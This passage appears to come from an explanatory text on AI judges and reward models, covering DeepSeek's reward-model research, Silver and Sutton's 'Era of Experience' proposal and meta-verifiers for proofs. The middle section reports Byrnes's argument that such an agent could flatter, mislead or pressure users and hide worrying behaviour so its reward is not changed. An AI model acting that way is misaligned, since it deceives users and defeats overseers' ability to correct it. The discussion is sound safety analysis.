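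In another DeepSeek project, *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a judge for general requests and used a second scorer to choose among its judgements. The judge writes principles suited to the request, critiques each answer against them, and gives each answer a score from 1 to 10. During training, it received a reward of 1 for giving the highest score to the answer marked best in the data, and $-1$ otherwise.

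When using the judge, the researchers sample several judgements and add up each answer's scores. Suppose three judgements give answers A and B scores of 8 and 6, 7 and 6, and 2 and 9. B wins by 21 to 17. If the third judgement rests on a bad principle, leaving it out makes A the winner by 15 to 12. A *meta reward model*, trained to recognize correct judgements, selects which ones to leave out. With 32 judgements per request, it raised the average benchmark score from 71.0 to 72.8.

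An earlier test by Liu and colleagues shows why the second scorer needs outside information. When GPT-4o wrote its own principles, its accuracy on a set of difficult comparisons was 75.9%, compared with 76.1% without them. Keeping only the principles that had led to correct verdicts raised it to 77.8%. The filter used the known answers, which a judge in ordinary use would not have, so the result measures how much good principles could help.

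### User feedback above, measured results below

David Silver, who led development of the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton proposed a different source of outside information in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They want agents to learn from measured results in the world, such as exam marks or heart rates, more than from people's opinions of their answers. A neural network would combine the measurements into a reward that suits the user's goal. For "improve my fitness", it might use heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked.

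The user's satisfaction would then adjust that network. The inner loop trains the agent on the measurements, and the outer loop changes how the reward combines them to make users more satisfied. This resembles the optimal reward problem, with user feedback as the measure of fitness. Silver and Sutton expect a little feedback to guide a lot of learning. For example, if an agent started using up the world's resources to make paperclips, signs of human concern could change its reward before it went too far.

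Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that this scheme would give a very capable agent reasons to deceive and manipulate people. An agent can raise reported satisfaction by serving its users well, but also by flattering, misleading or pressuring them. If it is pursuing the measured results, changing its reward would interfere with that, so it has a reason to hide anything worrying until people can no longer stop it.

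The essay contains a partial answer. Silver and Sutton compare their scheme to the way people set goals for one another and revise them when somebody games the system. They expect trial and error to correct many bad rewards gradually, but accept that it can't guarantee perfect alignment. This is reasonable for mistakes that users can see and that do limited damage, such as a fitness agent encouraging someone to walk on an injured ankle. It does not answer Byrnes's main worry, because the outer loop cannot correct behaviour that the agent hides from the people giving feedback.

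### When a second judge helps

If a judge needs checking, so does the judge that checks it, and the chain has no obvious end. This is a problem for a loop like Meta-Rewarding, where the same network filled all three roles and the third used no new outside information. Another judge of the same kind could easily have shared the bias toward high scores.

A chain of judges scoring other judges can end at one with independent grounds for its scores. In DeepSeekMath-V2, experts scored both the proofs and the verifier's analyses, so neither the verifier nor the meta-verifier had to rely entirely on the other. An imperfect second judge can still be useful. Suppose 60% of a verifier's objections are real, and a meta-verifier classifies real and invented ones correctly 80% of the time. Of the objections it accepts, 86% will be real, or 96% with a majority vote of five independent checks.

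Majority voting helps only if the checks are better than chance and their errors are at least partly independent. If each check is right 45% of the time, a majority of five is right only 41% of the time. If all five make the same mistakes, voting doesn't help.

A second judge also works better when its task is easier than the first judge's. Shao and colleagues argue that reviewing an objection to a proof is easier than finding one, and that models learn to do it from fewer examples. The verifier has to search the whole proof for mistakes, but if it claims that line 12 divides by zero, the meta-verifier can concentrate on line 12. A meta-judge deciding whether a chat answer deserves a 4 or a 5 must assess the whole answer again. This may be one reason the second check worked better for proofs than for chat.

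Even with proofs, the advantage disappears when the verifier finds nothing wrong, because the meta-verifier then has no objection to review. Running the verifier repeatedly helps if it has some chance of noticing the flaw. If that chance is 10% on each independent attempt, 64 attempts will all miss the flaw in about 1 case in 850. But if the verifier cannot recognize that kind of flaw, every attempt will miss it. The automatic procedure will then label the proof correct and train the next verifier on that label, unless an expert or a formal proof checker catches the error.
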